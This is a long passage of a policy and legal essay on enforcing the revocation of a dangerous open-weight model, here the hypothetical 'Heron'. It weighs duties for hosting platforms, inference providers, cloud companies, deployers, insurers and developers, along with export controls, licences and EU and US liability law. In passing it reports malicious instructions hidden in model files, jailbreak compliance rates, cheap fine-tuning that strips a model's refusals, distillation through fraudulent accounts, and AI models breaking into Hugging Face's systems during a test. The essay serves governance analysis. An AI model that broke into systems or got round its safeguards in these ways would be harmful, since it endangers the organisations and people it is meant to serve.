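The law is weakest for the sites that store weights. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, points out that no regulatory framework makes platforms responsible for the harmful models they distribute. In July 2025, Pillar Security reported a way to hide malicious instructions in a type of model file, affecting 1.5 million files. Hugging Face declined to treat it as a security issue.

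Fedasiuk suggests that the US Commerce Department could use an existing executive order to designate model repositories as part of the country's technology supply chain. The department could then require them to record where models came from and scan for known signs of tampering. A platform that already scans its files could easily check them against a list of revoked hashes too, though Fedasiuk did not have revoked certificates in mind.

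Fedasiuk also wants Congress to consider making platforms liable for what they host. That liability would need a limit, because a site with over two million models can't test them all. US copyright law generally protects a website that promptly removes infringing material once the owner complains. Similarly, a platform could become liable for Heron only if it kept the files up after a proper notice.

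Someone with authority would have to send that notice. The US government is badly placed to do so. Its voluntary review reportedly exempts American open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*), so federal officials may have no finding of their own to give a platform.

People can also switch to other hosts. Fedasiuk counts dozens of mirrors and third-party sites offering DeepSeek and Qwen models, and warns that strict rules could push developers towards foreign platforms that do no screening. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that governments ban many things that determined people can still get. A ban would push a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies would not want to look.

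MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary companies. But he also says that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a big company's cloud, which is true only of some models. People can download weights over BitTorrent and run small models on their own computers.

### Inference providers

A company that sells access to Heron can switch it off for every customer at once, as Anthropic did with its own models in June. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, calls firms that provide access to models the likely "least-cost avoiders", meaning the parties that can prevent misuse most cheaply. These firms can see new accounts, payments and suspicious patterns of queries. Stout mainly means developers protecting their own hosted models from copying, but a company hosting someone else's model can see the same information.

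The Commerce Department has used its supply-chain powers against Chinese-made connected vehicles. Fedasiuk proposes using the same powers to set minimum safety scores for models served through American clouds. In US government tests, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for comparable American models.

A rule like this should judge the service as customers receive it, because a provider can add filters that the weights alone lack. Heron's flaw is that someone with the weights can retrain it for $200, but a provider's customers don't have the weights. If the provider also forbids fine-tuning and watches for attacks, the issuer might reasonably let it keep serving existing customers for a few months. A provider that lets customers fine-tune Heron should stop offering it at once.

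An inspector could open an ordinary account and compare the service's answers with Heron's. Related models often answer alike, so a match would not prove that the service runs Heron, but it would justify asking the provider for the hash of the file it runs. The inspector should not rely on product names, because a provider may rename a model without meaning to hide it, as OctoAI did when it sold access to WizardLM-2. Middlemen make the search harder, because an American app can pass its users' questions to a provider in another country without the users noticing.

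### Cloud companies

Cloud companies also rent out bare machines, on which customers load whatever they like. The company knows who pays the bill but may not know which model is running.

A new US rule relies on that knowledge of customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, advanced chips need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies, including any with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that issued the rule, says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting round limits on chip shipments by renting the chips remotely. To comply, a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customers. An earlier US plan for cloud companies to report some foreign customers never took effect.

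This kind of check would do little to enforce a revocation. A criminal in Ohio who rents a few chips to run Heron would pass it, while a Chinese company with a harmless model might fail. The cloud company could instead scan its customers' storage for Heron's hash, but customers expect their files to stay private, and changing one weight would defeat the scan.

Two narrower duties seem more sensible, and neither would require the cloud company to search every customer's files. The company could forward the issuer's notice to customers who openly run models on its machines, as research tracking Ollama servers suggested for software flaws. It could also suspend a customer's account when an authority shows evidence that the customer is using a revoked model for attacks.

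A suspended customer may open a new account under another name. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Those accounts gave access to a hosted model rather than rented machines, but a cloud company checking identities would face people with the same skills.

### Deployers that must stop or justify their use

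A hospital or bank that runs a model already answers to a regulator, which can put a duty directly on it, just as airworthiness directives bind airlines. Letting a deployer continue if it can justify doing so would be a better rule than ordering everyone to stop, because some people need a dangerous model for good reasons.

Hugging Face had such a reason in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the company tried to study the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards interfered because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The model helped analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company.

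Suppose an issuer had revoked GLM-5.2's certificate in June because the model was too good at hacking. A flat order to stop using it would have taken the model from Hugging Face, but not from criminals with their own copies. Under the alternative rule, Hugging Face could have filed a short justification saying what it used the model for, who could access the file and when it expected to replace it. The regulator could still refuse a weak justification, and a hospital that wanted to keep using a model that invents drug doses would struggle to write a strong one.

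Inspectors can check compliance only if deployers know which models they run. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* advises organisations to ask suppliers where their weights came from, and notes that those who run a model themselves become responsible for patching and monitoring it. A hospital that recorded each model's hash on installation could answer a revocation notice in minutes, while one without such records might spend months searching, as many companies did with Log4j. Either hospital might still miss a copy on a doctor's personal laptop.

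The duty also needs a realistic deadline. When the United States decided to remove Chinese equipment from its rural telephone networks, Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but approved costs grew to $4.98 billion and the work was still unfinished after six years (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). A model is much easier to replace than a radio mast, but Sharma expects adopters to become more dependent on one family of models as they build up fine-tuned versions, tools and trained staff around it. A hospital could replace a general chat assistant within days but would need longer to rebuild and retest its discharge-letter program.

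### Public buyers and insurers

Governments have already tried excluding some AI models. According to Sharma, every restriction on Chinese models that Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. The annual defence law of December 2025 ordered the removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Virginia, Texas and New York have state-level bans. Fedasiuk describes two wider federal bills, one that would keep Chinese AI off devices the government gives its employees and another that would cover all the work of federal agencies.

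A government can impose these bans quickly because it owns its devices and can give orders to the people who use them. It doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous to the public or persuade people outside government to delete their copies.

Government bans on using a model do little to restrain anyone else. Fedasiuk reports that Chinese models grew from 1% of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. That figure is global and the bans applied to a few governments, so it doesn't show that the bans failed. But private buyers evidently didn't treat a government's refusal to use a model as a reason to avoid it.

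A ban that names a company is also a poor way to enforce a revocation. The Pentagon's order doesn't cover Heron, which comes from Montreal, and officials could miss a DeepSeek derivative inside a contractor's product. A purchasing rule could instead refer to the issuer's register and require suppliers to declare the base model of everything they sell. The models it barred would then change whenever the issuer revoked a certificate, without another vote.

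Insurers need no new law to act on a revocation. A hospital's policy could stop covering losses caused by the model 60 days after a revocation. The insurer might not discover a breach until the hospital made a claim, but it could then ask for records before paying. The hospital's managers would know this in advance, which gives them a reason to comply even if no inspector visits. However, an insurer that expects few claims may keep covering the model, and people who use Heron to attack hospitals are unlikely to have a policy.

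### Where export controls can still work

The US government used export controls in June to shut down two hosted models, but these controls have mostly not covered published weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that a January 2025 rule, since rescinded, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says the exemption was practical, because nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication.

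Khawam, a lawyer who worked on export controls at the State Department, accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights. Khawam argued in September that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints", meaning places that much of the traffic has to pass through and that a few companies control.

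The weight file fails that test because anyone with a copy can share it. Computing power comes closer to passing, since large models need advanced chips, few companies make them, and a data centre is hard to hide. The November rule applies this idea, but it controls who rents the chips, not which models they run.

The government might also restrict hosted access, but its legal authority to do so is less certain. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it unsettled whether a provider exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. A company ordered to stop serving Heron to foreigners could argue that it had only rented them a service.

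The government could also regulate what the model writes. An article in Just Security argues that today's leading models can probably produce technical information that export law already restricts, such as details of weapons, and that this problem remains whatever happens to the weights. On that view, an inference provider might break the law with a single answer to a foreign customer. But the article also finds the rules poorly suited to model outputs, because they were written for fixed documents passing between known parties. The rules would be of little use against someone who runs Heron on their own computer.

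Even well-aimed export controls may work only temporarily. Stout cites research on American export restrictions from 2007, which reduced China's imports of the targeted goods at first but also led affected Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents. Export controls also restrict only what foreigners can get, and Heron is just as dangerous when an American uses it.

### The dispute over Chinese models

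In the summer of 2026, American officials threatened to use several of these powers against a Chinese developer. But a year earlier, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had suggested that the government was against export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on several tests. Six days later, Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and "Entity List designations" were possible. ComplexDiscovery reports that a Moonshot executive had already denied such accusations, and that several researchers doubted there had been enough time between the releases of Fable and Kimi K3 for such training. Moonshot published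 the weights on 27 July.

The threatened measures would have quite different effects:

- The Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it. Stout points out that it doesn't stop an American from downloading a public model.
- Sanctions could restrict Americans' transactions with Moonshot. That would matter to a large company that wanted to sell access to Kimi K3, because the licence requires a separate agreement with Moonshot. It would matter much less to someone who downloads the file for free.
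- Host liability would come closest to the duties an issuer needs. Sharma wrote in early September that the administration was reportedly considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

Host liability could quickly get a model removed from the main American platforms, but this version would target models by country of origin. It would cover a harmless Qwen model that summarises emails but not Heron. It might also cover derivatives. Fedasiuk warns that a broad ban could include thousands of models fine-tuned by people with no connection to China's security services, and Sharma notes that Southeast Asia's main regional models are built on a mix of American and Chinese base models.

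Nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, objected to the president that losing Chinese models would raise their costs and entrench a few big American providers. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive shared a letter signed by 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. It urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to deal with improper copying through narrower legal measures. The letter had 77 signatories by the following Tuesday, including OpenAI and Google, and more than 230 by September, according to Sharma.

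Many signatories have money at stake, as ComplexDiscovery observes. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run downloaded models. The signatories may still be right about the cost to small firms. Anthropic, which also has money at stake because it sells hosted models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale copying, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

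Most of this argument is about banning a whole category of models. An order to stop hosting one model, based on published evidence of a specific danger, would do far less damage to start-ups and would be easier to defend. It would also address safety rather than copying. If Moonshot did copy Fable, Anthropic has a reason to seek compensation, but the copying is not evidence of whether Kimi K3 is safe for a hospital to use.

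Another article in Just Security argues that any barriers meant to keep particular people from using published models would probably fail to stop some of them and disrupt innovation. It recommends matching the form of release to each model's risk instead, but developers can no longer do this for a model that is already public.

### Whether published weights are protected speech

An American host that received a takedown order might challenge it on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to "prior restraints", which are official orders that forbid publication before it happens.

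Lawyers disagree about whether model weights count as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Yet they also conclude that restricting either an open release or API access would be a prior restraint. If they are right about API access, regulating inference providers instead of weight files may not avoid the First Amendment problem.

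Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that, because nobody knows how the courts will rule, any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections from the start. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. A takedown order for Heron could follow that precedent by lapsing after a few weeks unless a judge had seen the evidence and upheld it.

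Sanctions law presents a separate obstacle because its main statute exempts "informational materials". Stout notes that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok, and thinks measures aimed at services and transactions have the best chance of surviving in court. A free model file on a university's website looks a lot like a publication, while a company that charges by the word for a model's answers looks more like an ordinary business, even if Mark and Scher's warning still applies.

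The objection is weakest against the duties of public buyers and insurers, because a government that declines to use Heron, or an insurer that declines to cover it, doesn't stop anyone from publishing.

### How much use a revocation could reach

This example and its percentages are invented. Suppose people use Heron in three ways, and a different proportion of each group stops after the revocation. The share of all use that stops is the sum, across the three groups, of each group's share of use multiplied by the proportion of that group that stops.

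| Route | Share of all use | Share of misuse | Compliance | All use reached | Misuse reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference providers | 55% | 10% | 95% | 52.25% | 9.5% |
| Organisations' own servers | 30% | 10% | 70% | 21% | 7% |
| Private computers | 15% | 80% | 5% | 0.75% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 74% | 20.5% |

The revocation ends nearly three-quarters of all use but only about a fifth of misuse, because people with bad intentions prefer to run their own copies.

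The second figure is based on the generous assumption that 5% of private misusers will stop when asked, the same share as among other private users. If none do, the total falls to 16.5%. If half of the misusers who lose access elsewhere then download a copy, it falls to about 8%.

The relevant total depends on why the issuer revoked the certificate. If Heron invents drug doses, it endangers patients of hospitals that use it in good faith, so reaching 74% of use would prevent a lot of harm. If Heron helps criminals attack hospitals, the issuer should weigh the 20.5% against the number of lawful users who would lose a useful tool. In that case, the issuer might do better to ask hosting platforms to remove the files and let careful deployers keep using Heron.

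Some models, however, are too large for private computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, roughly 24 times the memory of a 64-gigabyte laptop. The files already use only about 4.5 bits per weight, which leaves little room for further compression. Most people who want to use a model of that size have to do so through someone else's data centre.

If Heron were that big, and 14 of the 15 percentage points of private use moved to inference providers that comply, the revocation would reach about 87% of all use. If private computers also accounted for only 5% of misuse instead of 80%, the result would depend almost entirely on where the other 75 points of misuse went.

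| Where the 75 points of misuse go | Misuse reached |
|---|---|
| All to inference providers that comply | 88% |
| 40 to those providers, 35 to hosts abroad that ignore the revocation | 55% |
| All to hosts abroad that ignore it | 17% |

For very large models, then, offshore hosting is a bigger problem than private copies. MacCarthy also sees it as the main gap. He proposes that the United States cooperate with China on narrow technical dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and notes that American and Chinese police already work together against online scam centres. He would also make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling in the United States, so a foreign provider that broke the rules could lose its American customers.

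The Commerce Department could also make refusing to serve revoked models a condition of licences for American chips, which many foreign data centres want. The November rule contains no such condition, and a data centre using Chinese chips could ignore one. Regulators may also lose the advantage that large models need data centres, since someone could train a much smaller model on a large model's answers and run it at home.

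## Duties, licences and liability that can still bind the developer

Lawmakers shouldn't order the Montreal company that published Heron to get every copy back, though they may want to because the company is easier to find than most of the people using it. Under an old rule of Roman law, nobody can owe the impossible, and the company can't delete files from strangers' computers. Fining it for that failure would be unfair and would give it no reason to take the steps it can take, because the fine would be the same either way.

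The rule doesn't excuse the company from paying. Someone who carelessly burns down a neighbour's barn can't bring the barn back, but can still owe the neighbour the price of a new one.

### What a developer can still do

At least seven duties would still be possible after an issuer revoked Heron's certificate. The time limits below are only suggestions.

| Duty | What would count as compliance | What to arrange before release |
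|---|---|---|
| Stop distributing | Take down every official copy within a day and ask known mirrors to do the same | A list of official download pages and who controls them |
| Notify known downloaders | Write to every address on file within three days, and again a month later | Contact details collected at download |
| Publish an advisory | Post the issuer's notice where the download link used to be | Hashes of every released file |
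| Offer a safer replacement | Release one, or explain publicly why that isn't feasible | The original training data and money for retraining |
| Share findings with defenders | Give the evidence to vetted testers and makers of threatened software | Contacts and confidentiality agreements |
| Report incidents | Tell the issuer within 72 hours of learning about serious misuse | An address where outsiders can report it |
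| Pay | Meet court awards and the cost of the other duties | A bond or insurance |

The company would comply by making the stated effort, even if the effort achieved little. If it wrote to 3,000 addresses and 1,000 messages bounced, it would still have complied. But it has to set up a way to collect addresses before release, because it can't collect them from people who have already downloaded the file.

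A developer that stops distributing a model should keep the model's page up, with a notice explaining why the files are gone. Runway deleted the whole page when it removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, so visitors found no explanation there.

A developer's download terms can't delete old copies, but they can give users a clear duty to replace them. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes the terms a research collaboration set for The Stack, a 6.4-terabyte collection of program code. Before downloading it, users had to agree to replace their copies with the latest usable version and to impose the same terms on anyone they shared it with. The project planned to release a new version roughly every three months, leaving out code whose authors had asked for its removal. People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023.

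Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, suggest requiring users to join a simple mailing list, which could let them stay anonymous. They accept that some people would see this as gatekeeping and that developers would have legal duties to protect the addresses. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for a powerful model, but probably not for a student's weekend project.

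The duty to replace the model with a safer version is the hardest to enforce. If Heron is dangerous because it is good at hacking, a safer version will be worse at legitimate security work, and retraining may cost more than the company has. A regulator can reasonably require the company to make a serious attempt and explain it publicly, but not to succeed.

### Whether a developer can take back a licence

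A licence is permission from the developer to use the model. Revoking Heron's certificate wouldn't end that permission, because the certificate's issuer didn't grant it. Whether the developer can end it depends mostly on the licence's wording.

| Licence | Operative words | When permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | "perpetual", "irrevocable" | Patent rights end if the user brings certain patent lawsuits |
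| MIT | "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge" | The licence is silent |
| Llama | "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials" | Meta may end it if the user breaks the terms |
| OpenRAIL-M, as used for Stable Diffusion | "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model" | The copyright permission is "irrevocable", but certain uses are forbidden |

The last of these is a responsible-AI licence, or RAIL, which lets anyone use a model for any purpose except those it lists. Its clause about the latest version would help if Heron's developer published a safer one. None of the four licences lets a developer end everyone's permission just because the model has turned out to be dangerous. Even Meta could end a user's permission only after that user had done something wrong.

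The MIT licence doesn't state whether it can be revoked, which leaves some room for argument, but Gagnon and colleagues say that developers generally can't take back an open-source licence. Their example is Microsoft's WizardLM-2, which had an Apache licence, so people who already had copies could keep using and sharing them after Microsoft deleted the original.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 307 (61.4%) used permissive open-source licences, including 223 with Apache 2.0 and 63 with MIT. Another 17.8% had custom licences that limited use, such as Llama's. For most of the 500 models, therefore, the developer has no clear right to withdraw permission.

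Some developers have switched between licences that restrict use and licences that don't. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, while Stable Diffusion went from a restrictive licence to an open one and back. The paper suggests that developers were unsure about use restrictions partly because no court had tested them.

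Gagnon and colleagues propose "modifiable" versions of existing licences, labelled M-Apache, M-MIT and so on, that would let a developer tell all users to stop using a model, move to a newer version or accept a new restriction. The developer would have to act in good faith to fix a shortcoming, avoid liability or prevent harm to society. It would also have to treat similar users alike and give them time to comply, and it couldn't use the power to start charging for a free model. Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the notice.

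One example is a model that analyses how people move, released to help prevent accidents at work. If its developer learned that others were using it to identify people in crowds by the way they walk, the developer could forbid that use and give everyone 30 days to stop. If the model turned out to contain hidden malicious behaviour, the developer could end the licence altogether.

One practical problem is that Git, the system behind most code- and model-sharing sites, has no effective way to notify people who already have copies. Another is that companies may avoid a model they could lose at a month's notice. Gagnon and colleagues reply that many companies already build products that can switch between models, but they admit that a replacement needs substantial testing, which could take longer than a month.

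Supporters of free software have a more basic objection. The Free Software Foundation holds that users' freedoms must be "permanent and irrevocable as long as you do nothing wrong". That rule protects users from a developer who changes its mind for selfish reasons better than a promise of good faith does. An issuer could help by requiring an M-licence for certification and allowing the developer to use it only after a revocation, so that the developer would need an independent finding before taking anything away from users.

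### Who could sue over a lapsed licence

Suppose Heron had an M-licence, the Montreal company ended it, and the software developer in Lyon kept using the model. The testing body that revoked the certificate probably couldn't sue, because it isn't a party to the licence. In most cases, a patient couldn't sue either. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) explains that the owner of the rights, or someone it appoints, must enforce the terms. The Montreal company would have to discover the violation and sue for breach of contract or infringement of its rights.

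The company might lose. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. If they are right, people never needed the company's permission to copy Heron, so withdrawing it wouldn't make copying unlawful. The company could still rely on a contract, but only against people who had agreed to one. That might include the developer in Lyon, who may have clicked "I agree", but not the student in Warsaw, who may have got the file from a friend. Chae and colleagues add that US courts are generally sceptical of terms that users could only have found by following a link.

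When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no model developer had gone to court for damages or an order to enforce its terms of use, despite many opportunities. Many image generators' terms forbid making sexual images of people without their consent, yet many people had used the models to do so. San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer, sued the operators of some of the websites involved.

Even a doubtful licence can influence a company. The Lyon developer has an address, a bank account and hospital customers whose lawyers may ask whether it has the right to use every component. It would probably replace Heron rather than explain a lapsed licence to its customers. The licence is unlikely to deter someone who uses Heron to break into hospitals, because that person already risks prison.

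A law can reinforce a licence. Under the California AI Transparency Act of 2024, certain developers must contractually require companies that license their systems to keep a feature that labels AI-generated content. If a developer learns that a company has disabled the feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the company must stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on who owns the weights. It is less clear how a developer could comply after granting an "irrevocable" licence.

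### Liability under the EU's new directive

Liability law determines who pays when a model hurts someone, and the European Union has recently changed its rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products that businesses put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. EU countries must write it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), but Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found in June that many were not making progress.

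The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but needn't show that anyone was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the injured person has shown that it is likely. The law firm Covington (2025) notes that the directive is expected to lead to more claims.

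The directive fits some of Heron's possible flaws much better than others. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, taking account of foreseeable uses. If Heron invents drug doses and a patient is poisoned, the patient has a fairly clear claim. If criminals retrain Heron and shut down a clinic, the clinic can't claim, because the directive compensates only individuals. A patient hurt during the shutdown could try, but would have to persuade a court that a model is defective because a criminal can misuse it, which seems much harder.

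It is also unclear whether the directive covers a file of weights on its own. The directive excludes information, such as e-books and source code. Weights seem closer to software than to an e-book, since a computer uses them to produce answers, but no court has ruled on this.

Revoking Heron's certificate wouldn't by itself decide a liability case. Courts must consider product recalls and other safety measures taken by authorities or the businesses involved, but these don't automatically create a presumption that the product is defective. A private testing body is neither an authority nor one of those businesses, so its decision would probably carry less weight, although courts must consider all the circumstances. Publishing a safer version of Heron wouldn't by itself make the old one defective either. If it did, a developer might avoid offering a replacement for fear of seeming to admit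 fault.

The developer's licence would be a weak defence. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but the directive prevents any contract from limiting what a business owes an injured person. Gagnon and colleagues point out that waivers of liability for bodily harm are also unenforceable in Quebec, where Heron's developer is based.

### The open-source exception

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a model for other researchers would probably be exempt. However, the directive describes open-source software as having openly shared source code, and many open-weight models come without their training code.

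A company can supply a product free of charge and still be acting commercially, so the exception probably wouldn't protect Heron's developer if it had published the model to attract customers for its paid services.

Supplying software in exchange for personal data also counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A university that asked downloaders for their email addresses could therefore put its exemption at risk. Using the addresses only for security notices, not for fundraising, should be safer. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by stating that keeping a contact list for safety warnings doesn't make a release commercial.

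When the exception does apply, it shifts liability to someone else. If the Lyon developer builds a commercial medical program on a university's exempt model, a patient can claim for a defect in the model from the Lyon developer but not from the university. The Lyon developer therefore has good reason to test the model before building on it.

### Defects that appear later

Under the directive, a business can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. A product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates for it.

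A company that hosts a model clearly keeps control of it, whereas an open-weight developer can publish a new version but can't make anyone install it. The directive's introduction says that manufacturers shouldn't be liable for missing security updates that they supplied but the product's owner didn't install. So publishing a fix would put Heron's developer in a stronger position, even if half of the model's users ignored it.

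Under this test, a developer could benefit from abandoning its model. If Heron's developer dissolved the team that worked on it and could no longer issue updates, it might argue that it had given up control and wasn't responsible for later problems. But that argument works only for defects that arose later, and most of Heron's flaws were in the file from the start.

The directive also provides a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. A developer can't use this defence just because it didn't know about the defect itself. Some countries may keep or introduce exceptions to the defence. How useful the defence is depends on why the issuer revoked the certificate.

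| Reason for revocation | Developer's likely defence | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The original test was faulty | Nobody could have found the defect | Poor, if a sound test already existed |
| A new technique revealed the flaw | Nobody could have found the defect | Better, if the technique was really new |
| The world changed around the model | The defect arose later | Fairly good, if the developer no longer controlled the model |

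The researcher who attacked Heron spent $200 on ordinary fine-tuning, so the Montreal company would struggle to claim that nobody could have found the problem before January.

People who substantially modify a model can become liable in its original developer's place. Unless product safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and increases the danger. Unlike the AI Act's rule of thumb, this test has no minimum amount of computing, so removing a model's refusals could qualify. The modifier must also supply the result commercially, which the anonymous person on BitTorrent presumably didn't do.

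### Negligence and later warnings in the United States

In the United States, each state has its own liability law. A person who sues for negligence must usually show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A revocation in June is weak evidence that a release in January was careless. The victim would need evidence of what a sensible developer would have tested at the time, and would have to answer the argument that a criminal, not the developer, caused the damage.

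Revocation matters more for what the developer does next. Many US states recognise a duty to warn people about dangers discovered after a sale. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a case in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, a man was seriously injured when he fell off the back of a golf car at a racetrack. The only relevant warning was on the dashboard, where someone riding on the back wouldn't see it. Three years before the accident, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back. The judge let the injured man's wife present evidence that Textron should have warned the car's owner after the sale.

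The court applied four conditions from the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law. A reasonable seller would give a later warning if:

1. it knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
2. it can identify the people to warn and can assume they don't know about the risk;
3. it can reach them, and they can act on the warning;
4. the risk is serious enough to justify the trouble.

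Textron knew which dealer owned the golf car because the dealer used to ask it for new stickers. After a well-publicised revocation, Heron's developer would find it hard to deny that the first condition was met, but it might be able to deny the second if it had never collected any addresses. This gives developers a reason not to keep records. A certification scheme could remove that reason by requiring a contact list before release.

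The duty could also last a very long time. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) quotes two of the *Restatement*'s main authors calling post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty". A fixed limit would be fairer for a model file, which never wears out. The EU's directive normally ends liability ten years after a product goes on the market.

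American courts are much less willing to require recalls. Bexis (2024), who writes from the defence side, cites decisions from across the country refusing to create a general duty to recall. Under the *Restatement*, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government specifically ordered a recall, or if the seller started one voluntarily and ran it carelessly. The reasoning is that recalls are expensive and government agencies can gather better evidence than a jury about whether a recall is worthwhile.

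A private issuer's revocation therefore wouldn't create a legal duty to recall Heron. The rule on voluntary recalls also gives the company a reason to promise specific steps it can carry out, rather than announce a "recall". If it announced a recall and then forgot to email half its users, it might be liable for carrying out the recall badly.

*Post-Sale Duties*, published by the insurer Medmarc, explains that a manufacturer can still be liable for a product that was defective when sold, even if it later gave a proper warning. But a prompt warning may prevent some injuries, and so some lawsuits.

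### Whether liability improves decisions before release

The best argument for liability is that expecting to pay for harm after a revocation could make developers more careful before they publish, while they still have a choice.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a thorough test of Heron would cost $300,000 and reveal its flaw. Without the test, there is a 5% chance that the model will cause $50 million of harm for which courts would hold the company liable. The expected liability is $2.5 million, so a company that could pay the full $50 million would be wise to buy the test.

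But if the company owns only $4 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is 5% of $4 million, or $200,000. That is less than the price of the test, so the company might rationally skip it, even though testing would be worth far more to everyone else.

Compulsory insurance could change that decision. If the company had to carry $10 million of cover, an insurer would expect to pay out $500,000 on an untested model and would charge at least that much. It could charge far less for a tested one, so the company would save money by testing. The insurance would still cover only a fifth of the possible harm. Insurers also have little experience with open-weight models on which to base their prices, and some might refuse to offer cover.

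A bond would require the developer to set money aside before release. If the developer then failed to issue notices or test popular derivatives, the issuer could use the money to do so. The money would be available even if the company went bankrupt. The issuer could return it in stages over perhaps five years, since most ordinary users will have moved to newer models by then.

One objection to this kind of liability is that it is retroactive, because the company released a certified model in good faith and someone later decided that the model was dangerous. The objection is strong against a rule that makes a developer pay for every injury after revocation, whatever it knew. It is weaker if courts judge the release by what the developer could have discovered at the time, and the developer's later behaviour by what it knew after the revocation. Like the EU's directive, the new rules should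 also apply only to future releases, because a developer can't go back and improve the testing it did before releasing a model in 2025.

Small developers complain that a large company can absorb the cost of insurance, but a university laboratory might stop publishing. Lawmakers could require a bond or insurance only for models above a set level of capability, which would leave out most small projects without exempting every small developer. Under the EU's directive, a business that builds a small company's software into its product can agree in advance not to seek repayment from that company, and the victim can still sue either one.

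Rules are hardest to enforce against foreign publishers. A developer with no money or customers in Europe may ignore a European court. For products from outside the EU, the directive lets victims sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in Europe, but someone who downloads a free model directly from a foreign website may not have dealt with either. Strict rules could then put careful local developers at a disadvantage without making foreign models safer.

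The directive reduces this problem when a European company builds a foreign model into its product. A patient could sue the Lyon developer for a defect in Heron, and the Lyon developer could try to recover the money from the Montreal developer. If it doubted it could recover the money, it might choose a model whose developer had insurance. That would give a foreign publisher a reason to buy insurance if it wanted European business customers and not just downloads.

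## Staged release and approval before the weights are public

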